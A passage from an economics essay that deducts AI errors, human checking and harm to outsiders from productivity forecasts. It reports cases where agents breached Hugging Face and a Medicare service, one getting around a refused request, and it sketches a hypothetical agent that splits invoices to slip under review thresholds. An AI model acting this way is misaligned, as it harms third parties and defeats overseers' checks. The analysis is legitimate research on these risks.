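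The slowdown probably didn't last. METR (2026) began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the ten programmers returning from the first experiment and by 4% for the new recruits, but the margin of error for each group included no effect.

METR thinks the true savings were larger, because 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without it. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, technical workers reported a median speedup of three times. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the earlier programmers had been, gave lower estimates of AI's value than any other group.

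The first METR experiment is weak evidence against a projection for the 2030s, but better evidence that checking and repairing a tool's output can take all the time the tool saves when it isn't reliable enough for the job.

### A company that reduced human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports results that are more favourable to the projections. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other developers normally review before they add it. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number its engineers completed.

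Pull requests per active developer rose to 2.09 times their earlier level. After allowing for changes that affected everyone in the company, He and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied output by 1.46. If working hours had stayed the same, that would be a time saving of about 32%, slightly more than Acemoglu assumes. Developers worked somewhat more days, but the researchers found that this explained at most a fifth of the increase.

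The company also reduced human supervision. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote any comments fell from about 39% to 21%. AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Yet the share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise. It should have risen if AI-written code had become much worse, or if human reviewers had been catching many serious faults that AI reviewers missed.

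This is some of the best evidence that firms can keep the savings while people check less. But developers undo a change only after someone notices a problem, and He and colleagues had no data on defects that stayed in the code or on service failures. Almost 200,000 pull requests are enough to reveal very rare failures, but only if someone records them.

The company was also an unusually good place to use AI. It did not limit spending on AI tools, and monthly spending on one of them, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was only 12% and could have been due to chance. The researchers therefore treat their estimates as an upper bound for the industry.

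Data from other companies suggest that quality can suffer. *Vibe Coding* (2026) cites figures covering 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for monitoring engineering teams. By May 2026, review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Faros has a commercial interest in such problems, and its figures don't come from a randomised experiment, but they do include incidents, which are missing from the study by He and colleagues.

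Reduced review also occurs outside companies with ambitious targets. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most open-source pull requests made by a person working with AI receive no explicit review before someone closes them.

### More code, but fewer extra releases

A saving on one task may also add much less to the finished product. Mert Demirer, who had worked on the Copilot experiment, and two coauthors used data on more than 100,000 developers to compare three generations of AI tools in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026). They counted commits, the batches of changes that developers save as they work. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside a developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work by themselves brought it to 180%.

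The number of software projects rose by only 50% and releases by 30%. In four large app marketplaces, the economists found more new apps but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months. They attribute most of the gap between code and releases to work people still do, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They couldn't tell whether the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

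These results are consistent with Acemoglu's formula. If writing code is only a small part of producing software, even a huge saving on it should have a modest effect on releases. The results are stronger evidence against treating a gain on one task as a gain for a whole job.

A 30% increase in releases is also about as large as the gain per task that the OECD assumes. But generative AI has advanced furthest in software, so other work may not match that increase soon. Even in software, the economists describe a process in which a person still has to review pull requests from autonomous agents before they are merged.

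## How much of the gain do errors and checking take back?

Having a person review an agent's work uses up some of the time the agent saved, and any fault the reviewer misses may cost the firm more later. A forecaster can subtract both losses from the saving on each task. Among the forecasters covered so far, only Anthropic has done so using data on how often an AI system succeeds.

### The net saving on a task

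The calculation needs four numbers, each a share of what the firm used to pay people to do the task (the failure rate is a share of tasks):

Net saving = gross saving − checking cost − (failure rate × loss per failure)

The gross saving is the labour that AI saves before anyone looks for faults. The checking cost is the time spent finding and repairing them. The failure rate is the share of tasks that still contain a fault when the firm uses the result, and the loss is the average cost of such a fault.

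A hypothetical firm pays clerks $3 to process each invoice. If AI saves 27% of that, which is Acemoglu's figure, the gross saving is 81 cents. The firm spends 15 cents, or 5% of the old cost, on checking. Errors remain in 3% of the invoices and cost $6 each, twice the old cost of the task, for an average of 18 cents per invoice. The firm keeps 48 cents, a net saving of 16%.

If every task in Acemoglu's estimate looked like this, his upper bound on the TFP gain would fall from 0.66% to about 0.39%. Only the 27% comes from experiments. The other numbers are made up, and small changes in them change the result a lot.

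| Checking cost | Failure rate | Loss per failure, as a multiple of the task's labour | Net saving | TFP gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 27% | 0.66% |
| 5% | None | None | 22% | 0.54% |
| 5% | 3% | 2 | 16% | 0.39% |
| 10% | 5% | 3 | 2% | 0.05% |

In the last row AI gets 95% of the tasks right and the firm still gains almost nothing.

Clerks make mistakes too, so the failure rate should be the AI's rate minus theirs. If clerks got 2% of invoices wrong, at the same cost per error, AI would add only one failure per hundred invoices. The net saving would then be 20% and the TFP gain 0.49%.

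The 27% also accounts for whatever checking people chose to do in the workplace experiments. If that was all the checking the work needed, the 5% should be left out, which gives a net saving of 21% and a TFP gain of 0.51%. But someone writing a practice press release for a researcher has less reason to check it than an employee whose customers will read it, so some further deduction is probably right.

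### Rare failures and spoiled products

If AI saves 27% of a task's labour cost and checking uses 5 percentage points of that, the firm saves 22% before failures. At a failure rate of 1%, that saving disappears if the average failure costs 22 times the task's labour cost. At a rate of 0.1%, the average failure would have to cost 220 times that labour cost.

For an invoice that takes $3 of labour, the break-even loss is 22 times that, or $66. If the agent sends $5,000 to the wrong account and the firm never gets it back, the loss is nearly 1,700 times the labour cost, and one such mistake in about 7,600 invoices would cancel the gain. For a consultant's report that took $2,000 of labour, the break-even loss is $44,000, and most mistakes in reports cost far less than that. Small failure rates therefore matter most in tasks that take little labour but involve a lot of money. Many of these are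 clerical tasks, which both Goldman Sachs and the IMF consider highly exposed to AI.

Poor work on a cheap task can also ruin an expensive product. Economists call this an O-ring problem, after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models the automation of a product that requires many tasks, where the product's quality is the quality of each task multiplied together. If five tasks each have a quality of 0.95, the product's quality is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77. If a machine then does one of them at 0.80, the product's quality falls to about 0.65. A formula that adds up savings task by task would include the labour saved but miss this loss of quality.

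Gans and Goldfarb's model also includes an effect in AI's favour. The worker has a fixed amount of time, so once a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend more time on the others. If the machine does its task at a quality of 0.90 and the extra attention raises the other four tasks to 0.98, the product's quality rises to 0.83, above where it started. Automating one task therefore changes the value of automating the rest, and a firm may need to automate several together before any of the automation is profitable. Adding up the gains task by task can overstate or understate the total gain.

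The O-ring problem makes the break-even figure of 22 easier to reach than it looks. If a task takes 2% of the labour in a product and a fault in that task ruins the whole product, the loss is at least 50 times the task's labour.

### Errors over a long task

An agent that takes many steps has many chances to fail. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake spoils the result, it will complete a 100-step task correctly about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to get about 99.9% of steps right.

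Correcting the agent midway greatly reduces the work lost to errors. If someone checks only the finished work and restarts the agent whenever the result is wrong, the agent needs an average of 273 steps to produce one good result. If someone checks after every ten steps and has the agent redo only a bad stretch, the average drops to 111. Even a reviewer who misses one bad stretch in ten would raise the chance of a correct result from 37% to about 90%. This takes ten checks instead of one, although each covers less work.

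This calculation overstates how often real agents fail, because many mistakes do no harm and an agent that runs its own tests can notice and fix others. It is therefore better to measure how agents perform on long tasks than to calculate it from single steps.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would take, at which the agent should succeed with a given reliability. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours for 50% reliability. In late February, METR's chart had shown 14.5 hours for the same model at 50%, but only about one hour at 80%. The gap was smaller for an older model, OpenAI's GPT-5. In *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that METR's figures at GPT-5's release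 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

If Opus 4.6 had the same risk of a fatal mistake in every hour of work, a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours would imply an 80% horizon of 4.7 hours. METR's figure for the 80% horizon was less than a quarter of that, so the number of steps is probably not the only cause of failure. An agent can also fail a short task because it is bad at that kind of work, and splitting the task into shorter stretches wouldn't help much.

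METR's time horizons have wide margins of error. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, because METR has few very long tasks and had to guess how long people would take on many of them. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that errors in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 30 minutes to 5 hours is therefore a much bigger advance than raising it from 3 minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases.

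When METR (2026) added more tasks in January, most of its estimates stayed within their earlier margins of error. But developers have since released stronger models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that METR's researchers now find the capabilities that matter for AI research harder to measure as they improve.

The tasks are also all software tasks with a clear test of success. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 post on Ramez Naam's website, argues that such tests favour clear-cut work over the messier work that people do in their jobs. Its main evidence is OpenAI's internal data on its own work, where the length of task that AI could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart had predicted.

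An AI agent that is only 50% or 80% reliable can still be useful to a business if its failures are obvious. For example, an agent might do a whole task by itself and save 95% of the labour, minus the 10% that checking takes. If a person redoes every failed task, the firm still saves 35% of the labour at 50% reliability and 65% at 80% reliability. But if half of the failures go unnoticed and each of those causes losses worth five times the task's labour, the firm loses the equivalent of 65% of the labour at 50% reliability and saves only 25% at 80%.

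### Anthropic's estimates before and after the correction

Anthropic's first estimate counted all the time saved on every task, regardless of the quality of the work. For *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025), researchers had Claude read 100,000 conversations and estimate how long each task would take a professional without AI and how long the user had spent on it with Claude. The average task would have taken about an hour and a half without AI, and Claude cut that by about 80%. The researchers arrived at 1.8 points a year by weighting each task by its share of US wages and assuming that everyone would adopt current models within ten years.

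On 1,000 software tasks with known durations, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real times, where 1 would be a perfect match. The developers' own estimates had a correlation of 0.50, so Claude estimated software tasks nearly as well as people do. Claude was instructed to include time spent reviewing the output, so the 1.8 points already account for some checking, though nobody knows how much.

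Anthropic (2026) corrected the estimate in the January edition of its Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. This time the researchers also had Claude judge whether it had completed each task. Claude judged that it had succeeded in 67% of chat conversations and 49% of requests through the API, which companies use to build Claude into their own software. The researchers multiplied the time saved on each task by its success rate, which lowered the estimate from 1.8 points to 1.2 for chat and 1.0 for the API.

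These numbers are roughly consistent. Multiplying 1.8 by 67% gives 1.2, which matches Anthropic's figure. Multiplying 1.8 by 49% gives 0.9, slightly less than the reported 1.0, probably because the tasks that contribute most to the total have higher success rates than the average request.

The correction for failures matters less if tasks within a job depend on each other. A teacher who plans lessons faster with AI still spends the same hours in the classroom. Those hours already limit the gain, so losing some of the time saved on planning makes little further difference. When Anthropic allowed for this dependence, the estimate fell to between 0.7 and 0.9 points before the correction and between 0.6 and 0.8 after it.

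Multiplying the saving by the success rate treats a failed task as if nobody had used AI on it. An 80% saving at 67% success becomes 54% in plain percentages, though Anthropic works with logarithms, which give somewhat different values. But a user whose task fails has usually spent time with Claude and then has to do the work alone. Counting that time lowers the saving to 47%. If each failure also causes damage equal to half the task's labour, the saving is about 31%. Anthropic defends its method by arguing that a task may have several parts and people may use AI only for the parts it does well, in which case multiplying by the success rate is about right.

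Anthropic has an interest in the result because it sells Claude. Claude also both estimated the time savings and judged whether its own work succeeded. The researchers compared its ratings with a person's on a small set of conversations and claim only that the ratings are directionally accurate. Nobody can tell from a transcript whether a contract later held up in court or a program crashed a month later. But Anthropic published the lower figures itself, and some of the ratings may be too harsh. Each API record is a single request and reply, sometimes from the middle of a longer exchange, so Claude may have counted some unfinished tasks as failures.

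The correction removes 33 to 44% of the gain. The 41% in the invoice example falls within that range by coincidence, since the costs in that example are invented. Still, based on Anthropic's figures, a deduction of that size seems plausible for the models of late 2025.

They also support the calculation about correcting an agent midway. API requests succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks that would take a person less than an hour, and about 45% on tasks that would take five hours or more. The success rate fell to 50% at 3.5 hours. In chat, where users can correct Claude as they go, it would fall to 50% at about 19 hours if the trend continued. Part of the gap may come from the tasks people choose, since companies and chat users bring different work to Claude and both may avoid tasks they expect it to fail.

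People are now giving up some of their chances to correct the AI. Anthropic (2026) reported in June that a typical chat session took 13 rounds of back-and-forth to produce a blog post or article. In Claude Code, its tool for longer agent tasks, the typical session that produced a blog post had a single instruction from the user.

### What checking costs

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the growing gap between the cost of automating a task with AI and the cost of checking the result. The cost of automation falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. How far the cost of checking can fall is limited by how fast people can read and think, and how long they have to wait to find out whether something worked.

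The model divides work into four zones. Adding up expense claims is cheap to automate and cheap to verify, so firms can safely hand it over. Advice on a thirty-year pension plan may be cheap to automate but too expensive to verify, because the result won't be known for decades. The other two zones contain work that is hard to automate, which people can verify in one zone but not in the other. Catalini and colleagues argue that the share of AI output people can afford to verify limits its real value. They think this explains why chat, images and short code snippets caught on first, since a person can check those in seconds.

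It doesn't always make sense for a firm to check. If 1% of tasks contain a fault, a reviewer catches 80% of the faults, and checking adds 5% to the task's labour cost, then checking saves money only if a fault costs more than 6.25 times the task's original labour cost. Catalini and colleagues worry that firms will skip checking even when faults are very expensive, partly because others bear some of the loss.

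They also expect good reviewers to become scarcer. An accountant learns to spot a suspicious invoice by processing thousands of ordinary ones as a junior, and if AI processes them instead, fewer people will acquire the skill. Checking could then become more expensive just as firms need more of it.

This theory includes no measurements, so it doesn't show how much firms spend on checking today. Its gloomier conclusions depend on verification remaining slow human work, but some verification is already automated. For example, a company can use a simple program to match every payment to an order, which takes no human time and catches any payment without an order.

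### Faults that are hard to see

The time needed for checking also depends on what kind of mistakes a system makes. Suppose an agent processes 1,000 invoices that would have taken clerks 100 hours, and 2% of them contain random, visible mistakes such as a misplaced decimal point. A manager who checks 100 invoices for 20 seconds each has an 87% chance of finding at least one mistake, and if she finds many she can check the rest. Checking the sample takes her about half an hour, or about half a percent of the time the clerks would have needed.

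Now suppose the agent's faults look like correct work, as when it splits a $9,000 invoice in two. Each half has the right supplier and a permitted amount. To catch this, the manager has to find the original invoice and compare it with the payment records. Checking a sample of 100 at five minutes each takes more than eight hours. The sample is enough to estimate how often the agent does this, but finding every case would take her 83 hours, nearly as long as the clerks took to do the work.

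A system that hides its faults also makes it harder to save money by checking selectively. Many firms look closely only at payments above a set limit, which works well if mistakes are equally likely in payments of any size. The agent that splits invoices keeps its faults below that limit. If the manager lowers the limit to $4,000, the agent may start making payments of $3,000. She has to keep changing what she checks, which she wouldn't have to do for accidental errors such as a misplaced decimal point.

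Catalini and colleagues describe agents like this one, which satisfy the measures people use without doing what people wanted. They conclude that AI needs continuing maintenance to stay aligned with human intentions, which would be a cost for as long as firms use the systems.

Hidden faults increase three numbers in the formula: the time spent checking, the share of faults that get through, and the damage each one does, because the firm finds it later. A forecaster who takes the failure rate from a study of honest errors will therefore underestimate the cost of misalignment, even if both kinds of fault are equally common.

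### Why the deduction may be small

AI systems are quickly becoming more reliable. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at software tasks of about five hours, and that Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours two and a half months later. If the 3% failure rate in the invoice example halved every year, the deduction for failures would shrink from 6% to 0.75% in three years, and a forecaster looking ten years ahead could reasonably ignore it. Users are improving too. In the March edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get a successful response.

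But firms may use better systems for harder work rather than for the same work with fewer failures. Anthropic warns that, for this reason, more capable models might not show higher success rates in its data. A firm that trusts an agent with $50 invoices may later give it $50,000 ones, and the firm's total losses could then rise even if the agent fails less often. The savings may grow too, so the firm might still benefit from the change, but better systems may not eliminate the deduction for errors and checking.

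The strongest reason to expect a small deduction may be that AI can also take over much of the checking. Suppose a second system reviews the invoices at almost no cost and catches 90% of the faults. The failure rate falls from 3% to 0.3%, and the firm no longer pays for human checking. Catalini and colleagues object that AI checking AI gives false confidence, because both systems may miss the same faults. If the second system can't detect a third of the faults and catches 90% of the rest, the failure rate is 1.2%, four times as high as the firm believes. The net saving would still be 24.6%, and Acemoglu's estimate would be about 0.60%, much closer to the original 0.66% than to 0.39%.

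That result holds for ordinary faults that cost twice the task's labour. Shared blind spots matter far more for rare, expensive faults, because the firm has removed the person who might have noticed them. The company that let AI review most of its code may have such faults without knowing it.

Finally, firms don't have to use AI where it loses them money. If AI saves 30% on half of the exposed tasks and loses 10% on the other half, the average saving is 10%. A firm that uses AI only for the first half saves an average of 15% across all the tasks. An economist who applies the average failure rate to every task will subtract too much, because firms will drop many of the worst uses.

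Firms can drop only the AI uses they know are losing money, and even the expert programmers in METR's first experiment didn't notice that AI had slowed them down. A finance manager who sees invoices paid in half the time has even less evidence of a loss, because duplicate payments may not turn up until the annual audit.

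## Do the estimates subtract harm done to others?

A firm has little reason to drop an AI system whose losses fall on others, and forecasters who start from the firm's savings will leave those losses out. The main exception is Acemoglu, who calculated how harmful new uses of AI might affect people's welfare. Such harm can also be hard to see in GDP, because some kinds of damage increase it.

### How damage can add to GDP

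Suppose another company's AI agent breaks into an online pharmacy's computers. The pharmacy pays $300,000 to outside investigators and lawyers, then scraps some servers and spends $200,000 on new ones. Its customers spend an evening changing their passwords, and some of them worry for months about who has seen their prescriptions.

Statisticians can calculate GDP by adding up every firm's value added, which is roughly its sales minus what it buys from other firms and uses up. The investigators and lawyers have $300,000 more in sales, and the pharmacy has $300,000 more in costs, so its value added falls by that amount if its own sales don't change. GDP doesn't change, although skilled people have spent weeks getting the pharmacy back to where it started.

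The new servers count as investment because the pharmacy will use them for years. If the supplier had spare capacity to make them, GDP rises by $200,000. GDP is a gross measure, so statisticians don't subtract the value of the servers the pharmacy scrapped. GDP would also rise if a government agency hired people to do a similar clean-up, because statisticians value most public services at what they cost to provide. The customers' time and worry have no price, so GDP doesn't include them.

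GDP doesn't always rise after damage like this. If the investigators would otherwise have done other work, that work doesn't get done, and if the pharmacy closes for a week, its lost sales lower GDP. So some of the harm would show up as slower growth in the official figures.

It still wouldn't show up in the projections. The pharmacy didn't use the agent, so none of its losses reduce anybody's measured saving.

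### Acemoglu's harmful new tasks

Acemoglu lists deepfakes, misleading advertisements, addictive social media and computer attacks among the new tasks that AI may create. Someone earns money from each of them, so they can add to GDP while making people worse off. In simplified form, he measures the result like this:

Welfare = consumption − externality

He based the size of the externality on an experiment in which Bursztyn and colleagues asked college students what TikTok and Instagram were worth to them. On average, students valued a month's use at $53 ($59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram) if others stayed on the platforms. But they would have paid an average of $19 a month to have everyone they knew leave.

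A student might not want to quit TikTok by herself, because she would miss the jokes and invitations that her friends share there. If they all quit together, she would miss much less and get her evenings back, so she can consistently prefer that none of them used it. Even so, the company can make money from her reluctance to quit by herself.

Acemoglu assumes that the company captures the full $53 as revenue. In the equation, consumption rises by $53 but welfare still falls by $19, so the externality is $72. The $19 is a net loss, equal to about 36 cents per dollar of revenue.

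He then estimated how large such activities might be. Revenue at the big social media and digital advertising companies came to about 1.64% of US GDP and spending on IT security to 0.28%, and he assumed that attackers spend at least a third as much as defenders. The total is about 2% of GDP:

2% × 0.36 = 0.72%

AI could then appear to raise GDP by 2% while lowering welfare by the equivalent of 0.72% of consumption. (One passage of the published paper has 0.072%, which is a misprint.)

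Acemoglu calls this attempt very speculative, and several of its inputs are rough. He notes that the total could be too high, because only part of digital advertising is manipulative, or too low, because it leaves out other manipulative uses of AI. He compares Meta's and Alphabet's worldwide revenue with US GDP, which makes the share too large. He bases the harm from computer attacks on how students feel about social media, for lack of a better measure. If only a quarter of the 2% came from harmful activities, the welfare loss would be 0.18%.

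He doesn't deduct any of this from the 0.66%. Subtracting the 0.72% would leave a slight loss, but that would be hard to defend because the 0.66% is an upper bound on the gains from existing tasks, while the 0.72% is an illustration of what new tasks might do.

The calculation also concerns harm that somebody chose, such as when a company uses AI to make its video feed more addictive or a criminal uses it to produce a convincing fake invoice. In both cases the AI does what its user wants, so making AI more controllable wouldn't remove the harm and might increase it. The 0.72% includes nothing for harm the user didn't intend, such as when an agent breaks into a pharmacy though its owner only wanted some research done.

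### The good products he leaves out

The economist Tyler Cowen criticized an early draft of Acemoglu's paper on his blog, Marginal Revolution. He thought the method was misleading, mainly because it leaves out the value of new products created with AI. Nobody can buy a product at any price before it exists, so its arrival can be worth far more than a small saving on an existing product. His example was Character.ai, a service that lets people chat with invented characters.

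Cowen also complained that when Acemoglu discusses new products, he focuses mostly on bad ones without showing that most new products would be bad. He found the comparison with social media unconvincing. He argued that people use the image generator Midjourney because they enjoy it, not because their friends have trapped them into it.

Cowen quotes Acemoglu's three reasons for leaving out new tasks: the tasks are hard to measure, the industry is more interested in automation and online advertising, and better uses may need new institutions. The first is a fair reason, but it applies as much to harmful tasks as to useful ones. The second is a judgement about the industry's interests, which can change within ten years.

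Acemoglu thinks AI could bring much larger benefits if developers built it for other purposes. Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI* describes Acemoglu's hope for tools that give electricians, nurses and teachers reliable information while they work. An electrician facing an unfamiliar fault could use such a tool to find the cause, provided it didn't make up the answer. The good new tasks Acemoglu has in mind therefore depend more on reliability than chatting with an invented character does.

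Cowen's objection works well against treating the 0.72% as a forecast of AI's total effect on welfare. If useful new products were worth 3% of GDP to people beyond what they paid for them, people would still be about 2.3% better off after subtracting all of Acemoglu's harm. GDP misses much of this kind of benefit too, because a free chatbot that saves someone a $50 consultation adds little to measured output. A projection that leaves out both the benefits and the harm could be too low as easily as too high.

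But a large benefit doesn't justify leaving out a cost. If new products add 3% and intrusions by AI agents cost 0.5%, the net gain is 2.5%. Cowen's test of whether people enjoy a product doesn't capture this cost either. Hugging Face's engineers may enjoy using AI as much as anyone, but their enjoyment doesn't measure what they lost when somebody else's agents broke into their systems.

### Agents in other organisations' systems

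The company Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for developers. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running entered part of Hugging Face's systems without permission. Hugging Face first took this for a criminal attack. According to Cameron's *The five-day gap*, it rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its passwords and keys, hired outside specialists and reported the matter to the police. Five days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible.

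OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to breach Hugging Face, and its staff said repeatedly at a security conference in August that the company "did not intend" what the agents did (Forlini, 2026, *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis*). By then OpenAI had found four other services that the agents had breached. In response, Anthropic had checked its own records and found three unrelated cases of its AI entering other organisations' systems.

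In the Australian case, an OpenAI agent was looking in June for public statistics on government spending on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. When the statistics service of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, refused its request, the agent found another way in and reached internal files. OpenAI says the agent saw no individual patient records. The company discovered the intrusion in August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, in an email that TechRadar's *OpenAI sends staggeringly casual email to Australian government* describes as oddly cheerful.

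Like the agent that splits invoices, this one exceeded its authority while doing the task it had been given. But this time the people who had to deal with the result had never used the agent.

### Who paid?

The published figures are mostly for OpenAI's own costs. By early August, it had used 3 million hours of computing on specialised AI chips to find out what its agents had done. Experts whom Forlini consulted valued this computing at $4 million to $15 million, most likely about $7 million. By October, OpenAI was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records, according to The News International's *OpenAI reveals new detail on Australia Medicare hack probe*.

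Forlini adds that OpenAI may not have spent anything extra in the summer, because it may have taken the computing from its research budget. The investigation would then have displaced other research, but even this loss might not show up in GDP. Statisticians count research as investment, so if OpenAI's accountants classed the investigation as safety research, recorded investment would be unchanged.

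Hugging Face's losses are harder to find. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, according to The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it*. The computing power was meant to help developers who use Hugging Face build defences against future attacks. Because the request was for a public good, the $100 million is a poor guide to what the intrusion cost. As of late July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to the request, according to eWeek's *Hugging Face Seeks OpenAI Agent Traces and $100M*.

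In Australia, much of the work fell to public servants. OpenAI's email recommended that the team running the service investigate the weakness and decide what to change. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that reveal delays and worries in Canberra. Taxpayers pay for the time officials spend on such work. As long as the officials' salaries stay the same, so does GDP, whether they are improving a health service or checking what an agent did to it.

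A task-based model could include some of these costs more easily than others.

| Cost | Who bears it first | Where a model could include it |
|---|---|---|
| Searching OpenAI's records | OpenAI | The price of AI, if OpenAI passes the cost on to customers |
| Rebuilding systems and hiring investigators | Hugging Face | A separate deduction for harm to others |
| Checking and repairing public services | Australian taxpayers | A separate deduction for harm to others |
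| Research that OpenAI postponed | OpenAI, and later its customers | Slower improvement in AI, which needs a model with changing technology |

If developers had to pay for all the harm their agents do, the price of AI could include the cost of that harm. For example, a firm might pay a clerk $3 to process an invoice that an agent could process for $2. If the agent causes an average of 30 cents of harm to other people per invoice, and its developer has to compensate them, the price might rise to $2.30. The firm would then save 70 cents, which is the true gain. If the harm averaged $1.20, the price would rise to $3.20 and the firm would keep the clerk. If the developer didn't have to compensate the victims, the firm would buy the agent anyway, and the firm and the victims together would be 20 cents worse off on every invoice.

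It is uncertain whether developers will have to pay for harm to others. Delangue said he believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, but The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* expected the case to raise questions about liability. Forlini says the law is unclear on whether an agent is an extension of the company that runs it.

OpenAI already has reasons to bear some of the cost without a court order. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will pay less for those shares if they doubt it can control its agents. This may be part of why it has spent so much on the investigation. But reputation is a weaker incentive when nobody knows about the harm. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* reports that companies could still choose whether to disclose such intrusions, which the Australian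 government planned to change.

The known costs are tiny compared with the projected gains. At $500,000 a day, a full year of OpenAI's review would cost about $183 million. Acemoglu's figures imply a US GDP of about $28 trillion, so a gain of 0.66% is worth roughly $185 billion a year, a thousand times as much. Harm to others would have to reach about $18.5 billion a year to reduce that gain by a tenth, which is a good argument for leaving such harm out of a forecast for now.

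The argument is weaker for a forecast of 2035, when agents may be doing far more work. Aghion and Bunel expect AI to affect 30% of the economy, compared with Acemoglu's 4.6%. If harm grew in proportion, $18.5 billion would become about $120 billion a year. That would be only 6% of their much larger gain, so harm would have to grow faster than the use of AI to offset much of that gain. It might if firms gave agents more access to valuable systems, or it might grow more slowly as developers learned from the early cases.

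The list of known cases is also incomplete. The News International reports that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations by October and expected to find others. The number its agents broke into may be lower, because OpenAI also sends notices when it isn't clear whether the information was meant to be public. In July, the known total was Hugging Face and four other services, so an economist estimating the harm then would have had a very incomplete list.

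### When many users fail together

A forecaster could try to estimate an average loss per firm from incidents like these and subtract it. Averages work well when failures are unrelated. Suppose 1,000 firms each have a 1% chance a year of an AI failure that costs $1 million. Together, they should expect to lose $10 million a year. If the failures are unrelated, the total will usually be within about $3 million of that, because one firm's bad year coincides with other firms' good ones.

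Now suppose all 1,000 firms use the same model, and it has a fault with a 1% chance each year of costing every firm $1 million at once. The expected loss is still $10 million a year, but together the firms would lose $1 billion in one year out of 100, on average, and nothing in the rest.

Most real cases would lie somewhere between the two. If *σ* is the standard deviation of one firm's yearly loss (how far it typically strays from the average), *n* the number of firms and *ρ* the correlation between any two firms' losses, then

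standard deviation of the total = *σ* × √(*n* × (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*))

With 1,000 firms, a correlation of only 0.1 between them raises the typical swing in the total from about $3 million to about $32 million. When there are many firms, even a weak correlation matters more than how risky each firm is by itself.

Shared failures are also easy to miss in the data. In the example with a single common fault, there is a 90% chance that ten years pass without a loss. An economist who looked at those years would estimate the cost at zero, although the true average was $10 million a year.

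Simultaneous failures can also raise the average loss. A firm that fails alone can hire investigators the same day, and its customers can go to a competitor for a while. If 1,000 firms fail in the same week, there aren't enough investigators and the competitors are down as well. If this made each failure last ten days instead of two, and losses grew in proportion, the bad year would cost $5 billion and the yearly average would be $50 million. A forecast based only on isolated failures would underestimate the average by a factor of five.

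Agents can also affect each other directly. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents worked together by leaving messages on shared boards, with no people involved, so a fault in one agent could spread to the others through its messages. But the agents in the 2026 cases belonged to the developers, so these cases don't show many customers of the same product failing together.

Some features of AI would limit this kind of loss. A developer that finds a fault in a widely used model may be able to correct it for every customer at once, whereas firms using different programs would each have to find their own faults. Firms can also buy from more than one developer or keep enough staff to do the most urgent work by hand. Both cost money, and a firm that looks only at its own risk will probably spend too little on them, because it doesn't count the harm its failure causes its customers and suppliers.

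None of the projections covered so far contains an economy-wide estimate of the harm AI systems do to outsiders when they exceed their authority, or of the losses from many users failing at once. The IMF's model of the world economy could in principle trace how such a shock spreads between countries, but someone would first have to estimate how many firms depend on each AI model and how long they could keep working without it.

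## Do the estimates allow for failures that slow adoption?

A firm that reads about another company's AI failure may put off buying AI, or buy it and keep it away from important work. Nearly every projection includes a number for adoption, which could reflect this effect. But most forecasters took that number from the history of other technologies, and their models don't adjust it if AI systems fail to behave as intended.

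### Adoption as a fixed curve

The OECD bases its adoption rates of 23% and 40% on the spread of electricity, computers and the internet, and Arnon bases his adoption curve on personal computers and cloud computing. Goldman Sachs also fixed its adoption speeds in advance, even in its slower scenarios.

Basing AI's adoption curve on those of electricity and personal computers is defensible, because those curves already include some delay caused by failures. Early electrical wiring started fires and early personal computers lost people's work, so some buyers waited. A curve based on them would be too optimistic only if AI's failures put off more buyers than those did, and nobody knows yet whether they will.

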